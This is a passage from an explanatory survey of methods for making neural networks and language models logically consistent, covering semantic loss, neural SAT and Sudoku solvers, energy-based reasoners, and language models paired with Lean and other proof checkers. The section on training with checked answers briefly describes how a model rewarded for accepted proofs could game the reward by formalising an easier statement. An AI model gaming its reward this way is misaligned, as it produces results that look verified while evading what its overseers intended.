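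A small residual is weaker evidence, because even when the two routes agreed to within 0.1, the models' direct answers had average errors between 0.21 and 0.41. On items described in words, some of that error may just reflect how a model interprets "usually".

### Training with logical rules

Developers can also penalize inconsistency during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat a network's outputs as independent probabilities pᵢ that statements are true. Their semantic loss depends on the probability that truth values drawn from these outputs satisfy a rule α:

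loss = −log Σ (over assignments that satisfy α) Π (true statements) pᵢ × Π (false statements) (1 − pᵢ)

Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form doesn't change the loss, because the same assignments satisfy both versions. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which does arithmetic on degrees of truth, usually lack this property.

Training a network with a rule can make it much more accurate if it also has some correct labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from 100 labeled images and many unlabeled ones. Adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The rule pushed the network to assign a single digit to each unlabeled image, and the labels helped it assign the correct digit.

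Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied the same loss to language models. They ask a model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and take its probability of answering yes as p₁, then do the same for "Is a daffodil mortal?" to get p₂. The rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" fails only when the daffodil is a flower and not mortal, so the loss is

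−log(1 − p₁(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4, the loss is 0.78. Raising p₂ to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, while lowering p₁ to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.06. The model can therefore satisfy the rule just as well by denying that a daffodil is a flower. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls this tendency implication bias and finds that it is common in losses based on fuzzy logic.

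Calanzone and colleagues avoid the problem by including the known truth value of the premise. If the training data states that a daffodil is a flower, only one assignment remains acceptable, with both statements true. Training then uses an answer key for the premise, and the rule extends it to the conclusion. They tested this on Llama 2 7B with simple facts about animals, plants and objects:

| Training | Factual score | A statement and its negation get opposite answers | Accepting a premise means accepting its conclusion |
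|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Labeled facts, no rules | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implications with known premises | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Negation and implications together | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The last column counts only rules whose premise the model labels true, so a model can't score well by labeling premises false. After training on implications, the model was almost perfect on facts and implications, but it gave nearly every statement the same label as its negation. If it labeled "an albatross is a bird" true, it also labeled "an albatross is not a bird" true. Testing only plain statements would have made it look very accurate. Training on both kinds of rule gave the best overall result, but it made the model somewhat worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction penalty) rose from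 52.3 to 62.2.

According to these figures, the negation rule alone made the model more consistent about negation but not more accurate. The paper's text, however, describes an improvement in the factual score.

### How consistency can improve without accuracy

Suppose a model gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.8 and "an albatross is not a bird" 0.4. There are many ways to make the two sum to 1:

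| | Bird | Not a bird | Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Smallest change | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 50% for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 |

The smallest change always reduces the total squared error, whichever statement is true. If albatrosses were not birds, the error would fall from 1.00 to 0.98. Dragonevskiy gives a general proof of this, but the improvement can be tiny and doesn't guarantee more right answers. When he adjusted a model's probabilities this way without training, its accuracy on pairs of paraphrases fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. Training with only a penalty for inconsistency also won't necessarily find the smallest change, because that penalty is zero in all of the last three rows.

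His training experiments produced both of the bad outcomes in the table. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on labeled facts and added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same question in two formats. The median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs did no better than chance on questions that required a short chain of inferences. Some of the collapsed models gave everything a probability of about 0.5, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

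Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared error on statements whose truth value was known. Eight of ten runs now met his standard for stability, and the median profit on negations averaged 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on the labeled facts alone, which is less than the spread between runs. When training worked well, consistency therefore improved by a factor of more than a hundred, but accuracy hardly changed. One of four runs with the 7-billion-parameter version still collapsed, scoring 51.3% on facts.

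The added penalty requires questions with known answers. On other questions, the betting penalty can only make a model's answers consistent with each other, so any gain in accuracy has to carry over from the questions with known answers.

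## Networks trained to solve logical constraints

Calanzone and colleagues trained language models on one logical rule at a time, and Dragonevskiy trained them on pairs of related questions. A set of statements can pass every check of this kind and still be inconsistent as a whole. A system that tracked consistency in general would have to handle many conditions at once. Deciding whether they can all hold together is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Researchers have trained several kinds of neural network on SAT and on related puzzles such as Sudoku.

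### Why satisfiability is a hard test

A SAT problem is usually a list of clauses, each joining a few variables or negated variables with "or". A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. A program can check a proposed assignment in a tiny fraction of a second, even for thousands of clauses, because it only has to find one true part in each clause. Finding an assignment that works can be much harder. A formula with 40 variables has 2⁴⁰ possible assignments, about 1.1 trillion, and each additional variable doubles the number.

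Solvers avoid trying them all by guessing, deducing and backtracking. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, give a small example, here with its variables renamed:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or not c)

If the solver guesses that a is true, the second clause forces b to be false. If it then tries c as true, every part of the third clause is false, so it backtracks and makes c false, which satisfies all four clauses. On some formulas such a search takes exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that always avoids this. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that any search problem whose solutions are quick to check can be rewritten as a SAT problem, so a fast method for SAT would solve all of them quickly.

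When a formula has no solution, there is no satisfying assignment to check, so only a proof can establish the result. Some proofs are short: (a or b) and (not a or b) together give b, and b with (not b or c) gives c, so no formula that contains these three clauses and "not c" has a solution. Other formulas need vastly longer proofs. If a network outputs only "unsatisfiable", the user has no quick way to tell whether it is right.

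### Solutions inside NeuroSAT's activations

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) describes NeuroSAT, a network that learned to search for solutions to logical formulas without ever being shown a solution. It represents a formula as a graph with a node for each clause and each literal (a variable or its negation). Every node holds a list of 128 numbers. In each round, the clauses update their lists using the literals they contain, and then the literals update theirs using their negations and the clauses they appear in. After 26 rounds, the network computes a score from each literal's list and uses the average to classify the formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

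This design guarantees some of the consistency that language models lack. Renaming the variables, reordering the clauses or swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula can't change the network's answer, but the guarantee covers only formulas in clause form, so someone has to translate the problem first.

During training, the researchers gave the network only one label for each formula, which was whether it was satisfiable. They made the formulas in pairs, adding random clauses until one made the formula unsatisfiable, then negating a single literal (a variable or its negation) in that last clause. The new formula is satisfiable because any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes every literal in the original last clause false, so negating one makes the clause true. With 40 variables, the two formulas differ in one literal out of about a thousand, so counting clauses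 or literals can't distinguish them.

NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. On a typical satisfiable formula, its scores leaned slightly toward "unsatisfiable" for several rounds, then suddenly switched to "satisfiable". At that point, the vectors representing the literals (variables and their negations) formed two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, then tried the reverse, and checked both assignments against the formula. This solved 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Contrast-consistent search also does not identify which side means "true", but here both options can be checked against the formula.

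The network's output seems to depend on the solution, since the clusters appeared almost every time the network output "satisfiable", and it almost never produced that output for an unsatisfiable formula. The researchers did not edit the activations to test this directly.

The network could also solve formulas unlike those in its training data, which had at most 40 variables. It solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in the usual number of rounds, and 25% in four times as many rounds. It also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded puzzles about small graphs, such as coloring the nodes so that no two neighbors share a color.

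When a formula was unsatisfiable, NeuroSAT kept searching and never became highly confident that no solution existed. The researchers trained another copy on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. That copy was right 100% of the time, but the researchers suspected it had only memorized the three patterns.

NeuroSAT was far less reliable than exact solvers, which handle practical problems with millions of variables. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) used the same architecture to help an exact solver, MiniSat. The network predicted which variables were involved in a contradiction, and MiniSat used the predictions to decide where to branch. MiniSat then solved 10% more problems from a 2018 competition within the time limit. A bad prediction could slow MiniSat down but couldn't make its answer wrong, because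 MiniSat still did all the deductions.

### A list of remaining options

*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) combines NeuroSAT's kind of network with newer methods for training very long computations. In the version of its Sudoku network closest to NeuroSAT, each cell exchanges messages with its row, column and block. Each cell has a working memory, which changes in every round of messages, and a state representing its current answer, which changes only after a whole cycle of rounds. Training adjusts the parameters after every few cycles and saves memory by tracing errors back through only the most recent cycles.

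Their most distinctive method adds a lattice, which here means a list of the options still open for each cell. It works as follows:

1. Every blank cell starts with all nine digits.
2. After several cycles, the network gives each remaining digit a probability that it should stay. A program deletes those below 0.1.
3. If a cell has no digits left, the search starts again from the original puzzle.
4. If the puzzle is still unsolved, the program picks an undecided cell at random and fixes it to a digit drawn from the network's probabilities.
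5. The shortened lists become the input for the next step.

Between restarts, the search can only remove digits from the lists. If step 2 deletes the correct digit or step 4 guesses wrong, the correct digit can't return until the search fails and restarts. A lattice model with fewer than 24,000 parameters solved 99.1% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult puzzles.

For SAT, each variable is undecided, fixed or in conflict. Training doesn't need solutions, because it applies the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues to each clause separately, using only the network's own probabilities. While the lattice version runs, it tests the current assignment against every clause and uses any failures to choose its next step. Because of this test, it can run out of time but never return a wrong assignment, even if the network has learned nothing.

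The table gives the percentage of formulas solved. Medium formulas have 40 to 200 variables. Hard formulas have 200 to 400 variables in the mixed set, which resembles NeuroSAT's training data, and 200 to 300 in the 3-SAT set, where every clause has three parts. The models tested on hard formulas had trained only on medium ones.

| | Medium, mixed | Medium, 3-SAT | Hard, mixed | Hard, 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
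| NeuroSAT | 37.3 | 41.6 | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| New model, one run | 36.6 | 42.8 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| New model, best of 64 runs | 55.8 | 63.2 | 26.7 | 44.8 |
| New model with lattice | 72.5 | 76.1 | 12.3 | 29.5 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both models get one run and neither tests clauses. The new model does about as well as NeuroSAT on medium formulas and solves roughly 1.5 times as many hard ones, with 65,000 parameters to NeuroSAT's 430,000. With the lattice, it scores nearly twice as high as NeuroSAT on medium formulas. On another set of 3-SAT formulas, also with the lattice, it scored 95.6%, compared with 92.4% for QuerySAT, a network from *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) that evaluates its own assignments as it runs. The lattice helps less on hard formulas. Running the model 64 times without it solves more of them, but still fewer than half.

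Every formula in these tests has a solution. A user who didn't know that in advance couldn't tell whether a failed search meant that no solution exists or that the model needed more time.

### When the model judges its own answers

The "best of 64" row depends on a learned score that estimates whether an answer is correct. For SAT, this score picked out solutions fairly well, though checking all 64 assignments against the clauses would be quick and at least as accurate. The score was much less useful on larger puzzles of other kinds.

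One of these was the N-Queens puzzle, which requires placing N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. After training on 10-by-10 boards with a few queens already in place, the best configuration completed 63% of 16-by-16 boards in a single run. When Salvatori and colleagues generated several answers and used a program that checks the rules to pick a correct one, they solved nearly every board up to 20-by-20. Using the learned score to choose among the answers gave results no better than a single run.

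Mazes gave a similar result. Models trained on 30-by-30 mazes solved 81% of 90-by-90 mazes when run for a fixed number of steps. Using the learned score to choose among 16 varied runs did worse than a single ordinary run at every size, even though the 16 runs included a correct solution about as often as the single run found one. In both puzzles, the network often produced a correct answer that could not be identified from its learned score.

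### Energy-based reasoning

That system uses its score only to evaluate states that another part of the network has computed. An energy-based model uses its score, called an energy (lower is better), both to compute states and to evaluate them.

A hand-written energy shows the idea. Suppose exactly one of a and b must be true, and let both take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). One suitable energy is

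E(a, b) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which is 0 when one is true and the other false, and 1 when both are true or both false. At a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the energy is 0.46. Its slope is 2b − 1 = −0.2 in the direction of a and 2a − 1 = 0.4 in the direction of b. Subtracting half of each slope gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, with an energy of 0.32. One more step, with the values capped at 0 and 1, gives a = 1 and b = 0, which is a solution.

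Starting from a = b = 0.5 would fail because both slopes are zero there. The process would stop immediately, with an energy of 0.5 and no solution.

Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, train a network to compute the energy instead of writing it by hand. The energy E(z; x) depends on the puzzle x and on a list of numbers z, the model's internal state, from which another step reads the completed grid. It has three uses:

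- **Refinement:** each step moves the state downhill, z ← z − α∇E(z; x), where ∇E is the slope and α the step size. The model also adds some noise and keeps z within a fixed range.
- **Stopping:** the process ends when the slope falls below a threshold.
- **Selection:** of several runs from different random starts, the model keeps the one with the lowest energy.

Training compares the grids read from the state with correct solutions. A further penalty pushes the state to settle when the grid is right and to keep moving when it is wrong. Without this penalty, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 99.0% to 45.3%. Replacing the downhill steps with an update the network learned directly reduced accuracy to 60.1%, although the researchers had not designed the rest of the system for that kind of update.

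The finished model has 1.8 million parameters. The table compares its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme with that of two other recent networks that refine an internal state:

| | One run | Several runs |
|---|---|---|
| EqR | 93.0% | 99.8% (128 runs) |
| Looped Flows | 97.9% | 99.3% (5 runs) |
| Energy-based reasoner | 99.4% | 99.9% (5 runs) |

Chen and colleagues report that their model reaches 99.9% with 345 times less computation than EqR. Much of the reduction comes from using 8 runs instead of EqR's 128, and stopping early cuts computation by a further factor of about 11. Looped Flows came close to 99.9% with only five runs, so the reduction compared with Looped Flows would probably be much smaller.

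On N-Queens boards with some queens already placed, the model's answer from a single run was always valid at 8-by-8 and valid 99.5% of the time at 10-by-10. Such boards can have many solutions. With 20 runs, the model found 92.0% of the different solutions it could have found at 10-by-10, compared with 57.5% for the previous best model.

Energies are also easy to combine. In *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, Oarga and Du (2025) trained an energy on the rows of a single solved 8-by-8 board, then added copies of it together for every row, column and diagonal. This produced 97 valid boards out of 100, while the best earlier method produced 41. Oarga and Du warn that adding energies can create low points that are not solutions.

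A learned energy can have such low points too. Correct runs usually ended at lower energies than wrong ones, and choosing by energy was nearly as accurate as choosing with the answer key. But the Sudoku-Extreme test set has 422,786 puzzles, so an accuracy of 99.9% still leaves about 400 wrong grids. This hardly matters in Sudoku, because a program can catch every wrong grid by checking the rows, columns, blocks and starting digits. A learned score would be most valuable for problems with no such check, where nobody would notice its mistakes.

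### Next-token predictors trained on written searches

A transformer of the kind used in language models can also write out a search one token at a time. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a seven-layer transformer can do this correctly for any 3-SAT formula up to a chosen size, whether or not the formula has a solution. They set the transformer's parameters by hand instead of training them.

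The main operation counts, for each clause, how many parts the current assignment has not made false. A count of zero means a contradiction, and a count of one means the remaining part must be true. In the example from Phua and colleagues, once a is true and b is false, only "not c" is left in the third clause, so c must be false and the solver can skip the wrong guess. One attention mechanism can do this for all clauses at once.

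In the worst case, a formula with p variables can require p × 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In tests with up to 20 variables, the model never used more than about 500 tokens, and all its answers were right.

Pan and colleagues trained ordinary language-model architectures on 500,000 written-out searches involving formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. The models' verdicts were more than 99% accurate on formulas within the same range, but accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. So the architecture can represent a correct procedure, but this training did not produce one that worked at every size.

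Unlike NeuroSAT's verdict, a written search can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, provided every step is valid and every branch fails. But the steps need checking, because a model can reach the right verdict through a flawed search. One model, tested on a different kind of formula from those it had trained on, gave the right verdict 99.99% of the time, though only 88.7% of its searches were correct throughout.

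Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, trained a 42-million-parameter GPT-2-style model to apply simple rules, guess when no rule applies and backtrack from dead ends. It solved 98.9% of random Sudoku puzzles and 99% of small problems in 1-in-3 SAT, where exactly one part of each three-part clause must be true. The example they print has 25 variables. They built each problem around a known solution, so the model was never tested on an unsatisfiable one.

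Next-token prediction has a drawback here that resembles the problem with false text. The written searches contain wrong guesses, and a model trained to predict them learns to make wrong guesses too. Giannoulis and colleagues therefore trained a second Sudoku model only on searches that succeeded, and allowed it one guess at a time before restarting. They also changed the loss for the guess to

1 / Σ pᵢ

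where the sum covers all guesses that lead to a solution by simple rules alone. This is the average number of attempts needed, so if those guesses have a total probability of 0.4, the model needs 2.5 attempts on average. Accuracy rose to 99.8%. The median number of guesses was 1.5, compared with 2.2 under a more standard loss.

Phua and colleagues found a subtler problem, involving the order in which a solver makes its guesses. That order doesn't affect whether a partial assignment contradicts a clause, so it shouldn't affect a model's decision to continue or backtrack. They trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on 5,000 written records of searches for solutions to 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. A separate program made the deductions and marked any contradiction, while the model chose guesses and decided when to backtrack.

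Across 28,420 pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes, the model's top-ranked next action was the same in only 71% of pairs. This is like a language model changing its answer when a question is reworded, except that here the only difference is the search history, which is irrelevant to the choice of next action.

As a remedy, they blocked the model's attention to earlier steps, so that it could read only the problem and the current state. The table shows the percentage of formulas solved:

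| | Full history in the input | Only the current state in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Attention to earlier steps blocked | 28.9 | 93.4 |

Blocking attention necessarily made the decisions identical in all the pairs. The researchers attribute the low score of 28.9% to long inputs, in which the current state appears later than in any training example.

Transformers can learn the right rule without this change. One with ordinary attention solved 93.0% after training on 100,000 separate states with no history. The failure therefore seems to come from predicting the next token in long transcripts, where a model can use the history as a shortcut. Phua and colleagues suggest that language models searching through their own reasoning may have the same problem, but they did not test any language models. Their models handled only contradictions that the outside program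 had already exposed. Trying to train them to recognize a hopeless state earlier did not help.

### The claims for Kona

In January 2026, the San Francisco company Logical Intelligence (2026) announced an energy-based model called Kona 1.0 and plans for pilot programs in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors. In *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning*, Payne (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chairs the company's technical research board.

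Logical Intelligence's product page, *Kona 1.0*, promises "Certainty, Not Probability" and presents the model as a layer that decides which actions a system may take. The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* states that Kona produces a whole chain of reasoning at once and can score unfinished chains, which lets it locate the step that broke a constraint. Its *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) claims "sharp advantages" over language models on problems that need verifiably accurate solutions.

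To support these claims, Logical Intelligence has published blog posts and a live demonstration in which Kona competes with language models at Sudoku. There seems to be no technical paper on Kona. The company has released a white paper on Aleph, a different system that proves mathematical theorems.

Solving Sudoku is weak evidence that a system can reason generally, since a network with under 24,000 parameters can solve 99% of very hard puzzles. Comparisons with language models also depend on which methods the models may use. Giannoulis and colleagues gave Sudoku puzzles to five language models from 2024 and 2025 and told them not to use code or backtracking. None of the models solved a puzzle.

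Whether Kona can provide the promised certainty depends on how its energy is computed. If Kona learns the energy from examples, as Chen and colleagues' model does, a low energy is at best strong evidence that an action obeys the rules. If a program computes the energy exactly from written rules, an energy of zero could guarantee that the action obeys them, but not that the rules or the data describe the world correctly. The experiments with Sudoku, queens and formulas don't test whether the rules and data are correct, because each puzzle's statement contains all the relevant facts.

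## Language models joined to solvers and proof checkers

A language model can translate a logical problem into a formal language and have an exact program solve it, such as the satisfiability solvers described earlier. It can also write a whole proof and submit it to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because their hallucinations do no harm. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

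### One word problem, translated twice

Consider this problem:

> The vault is open only if the manager has entered the code. If the green lamp is on, the manager has entered the code. The green lamp is on. Is the vault open?

Let v be "the vault is open", m "the manager has entered the code" and g "the green lamp is on". A correct translation is

(if v then m) and (if g then m) and g

To find out whether v follows, the solver adds "not v" and looks for an assignment that makes every statement true. It finds one, with g and m true and v false, so the vault doesn't have to be open. It then replaces "not v" with "v" and finds another, with all three true, so the vault doesn't have to be closed either. The system correctly answers that there isn't enough information, because the vault can't open without the code but might also need a key.

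Now suppose the model mistakes "only if" for "if" and writes the first condition as "if m then v". With "not v" added, no assignment works, because g forces m to be true and m forces v to be true. The solver therefore reports that the vault must be open. Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use, accepts a proof of the same conclusion:

```
example (v m g : Prop) (h1 : m → v) (h2 : g → m) (h3 : g) : v := h1 (h2 h3)
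```

Everything before ":=" states the claim that v holds given the three conditions h1, h2 and h3. The rest is the proof, which uses h2 to get from g to m, then h1 to get from m to v. If h1 had its correct form, v → m, Lean would reject this proof, because h1 would need a proof of v but receive a proof of m. So Lean can catch a mistake in the reasoning but not the mistake in the translation, because it never receives the English problem.

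### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested eight systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean, using 227 university-level statements. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models from different families both judged it faithful. Their own system's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the full test. Human reviewers checked all of its rejected translations and confirmed errors that accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between those figures, so more than a quarter of its translations that compiled did not match the English statements.

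*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small an error in translating a theorem into Lean can be. It uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which implies, for example, that a smooth curve drawn between two fixed endpoints has a highest point. In the correct statement, there is some point x that is at least as high as every point y. If a translation swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", the statement becomes that for every y there is some x at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, and other proofs might then cite the result as if it were the real theorem.

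Another translation in the same paper omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. That makes the statement false, since an empty set is compact but has no highest point. Yet this is the most literal translation, because the English sentence omits the condition too. A good translator has to add what mathematicians take for granted. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) looks for a faithful translation rather than a single authoritative one, because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) notes that no procedure decides whether one ordinary text supports another, so researchers can only estimate it.

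### Fermat's Last Theorem

Translation errors matter much less when a person specifies the final statement and the model writes everything else. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example because its statement is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap in an earlier version.

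Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of agents running on an internal Claude model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument and is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

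The agents made many mistakes. On the last morning, one of them approved a false lemma in review. Another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had only argued about. Such mistakes could waste time, but a false lemma could not become part of the finished proof unless Lean itself was faulty.

The agents' platform had checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that the other theorems it relied on were true. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt the whole proof as a single project, which would have failed if the result depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement. Many of the intermediate theorems are restricted versions of famous results, but this can't weaken the conclusion, because the proof still ends at a statement that people had fixed in advance. Kevin Buzzard,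 who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, said that the proof makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

Checkers can have bugs too, although Kleppmann calls it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug that made a short, bogus proof of this same theorem appear to pass. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a later version fixes it. Using a second checker reduces this risk. Anthropic also ran its proof through nanoda, an independent rewrite of Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. Nanoda accepted the whole proof, so an error would have to get past two separately written programs.

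### A 15,000-page proof, with corrections

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, which its staff and dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many problems in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different approach.

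A model that only imitated these articles would have reproduced their errors. The proof checker revealed the errors by rejecting the faulty steps.

Systems built from text predictors, with further training and an outside check, can now establish mathematical truths. People had already proved both of these theorems, but Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. It adds that Claude developed Lean proofs in parallel with many of its recent results.

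These successes are also indirect evidence about the models. Lean checks a proof the same way whatever its source, so a program that typed random characters would eventually produce one that Lean accepts, but not in any practical amount of time. Claude's agents generated about six billion tokens for some 30,300 theorems, or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem. To succeed at that rate, the model must be far better than chance at choosing true statements and steps that work. The success rate doesn't show how the model represents that information, or that it has a single truth direction for mathematics.

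### Proofs about software

Computer programs can also be checked exactly, though a proof about a program depends on more assumptions. Developers often look for errors by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the tested code would not fail on any input below a certain size (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

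The proofs cover 123 open-source libraries and inputs of up to 64 megabytes. A 64-megabyte input has more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, too many to test. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, and that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

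The guarantee has limits that the Fermat proof doesn't have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it applies to 239 particular test programs running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that the verified program needs to run.

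A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, as when an online shop applies the same discount twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these errors break implicit rules about how the software should work, and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to write the rules down first. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that some properties can't be expressed in a given formal language. A written rule can also be empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a condition that is defined to be true of every number, so a verifier would correctly report that any program satisfies it, without showing that the program works as intended.

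### Training on checked answers

A checker can filter a model's answers and also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as the automatic tests of code described earlier do. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs of a statement and the checker accepts one. The accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A common method subtracts the average reward, 0.01, from each, which leaves a weight of 0.99 for the accepted proof and −0.01 for each of the others. Training then changes the parameters to make the accepted proof more likely and the others slightly less likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model may write valid proofs more often even when no checker is running.

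Rewarding a model when a checker accepts its proof differs from training it to imitate text. In 1908, a large prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. A model trained only to predict such submissions would learn to write more of them. When the reward comes from a checker, how common an argument is in the training text makes no difference, as long as the model sometimes produces a valid one. The model can even learn from proofs that nobody has written before.

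The semantic loss described earlier instead uses logic during training, to measure how well a network's output satisfies a set of rules. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, call such methods soft encodings and warn of "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network satisfies the rules under an interpretation that nobody intended. For example, a rule might require a car to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light would still stop whenever it should, so the rule alone can't correct the swapped labels.

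Rewarding a model for accepted proofs can create a similar problem. If the model writes both the formal statement and its proof, it can earn the reward by choosing an easier statement, such as the trivial version of the theorem about maximums. Fixing the statement in advance prevents this, but for a large set of problems, a person or another model still has to translate every statement correctly.

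### A logic that consults a language model

In all these systems, the model writes something and the exact program checks it. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025), a logical reasoning program instead controls the process and queries a language model about individual facts as needed.

Language models contradict themselves, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction entails everything. Suppose a model accepts both "albatrosses are birds" and "albatrosses are not birds". The first statement implies that albatrosses are birds or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out that albatrosses are birds, so the moon is made of cheese. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, which blocks such inferences.

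The program turns each basic fact into a sentence and asks the model two separate questions: can it verify the sentence, and can it refute it? It takes a majority vote over several answers to each question. The pair of results serves as the truth value:

| Can verify | Can refute | What the pair means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | Too little information |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting information |

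(Each entry can also be undefined, if the model gives no usable answer.)

In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on whether one counts earlier discoveries by Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers. The program works out the values of compound statements from these pairs. Negation swaps the two entries. When all the entries are defined, "p and q" is verified if both parts are verified, and refuted if at least one is refuted.

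Allen and colleagues prove that using a language model in this way preserves soundness. If the reasoning program can derive a conclusion φ from premises Γ, the inference is valid whatever truth values the model supplies:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ under every interpretation that a language model supplies

They also prove the converse, completeness, which means that the program can derive every inference that is valid under all such interpretations. The proofs are short because the model's answers are just an assignment of truth values, and the logic was already sound and complete for every assignment.

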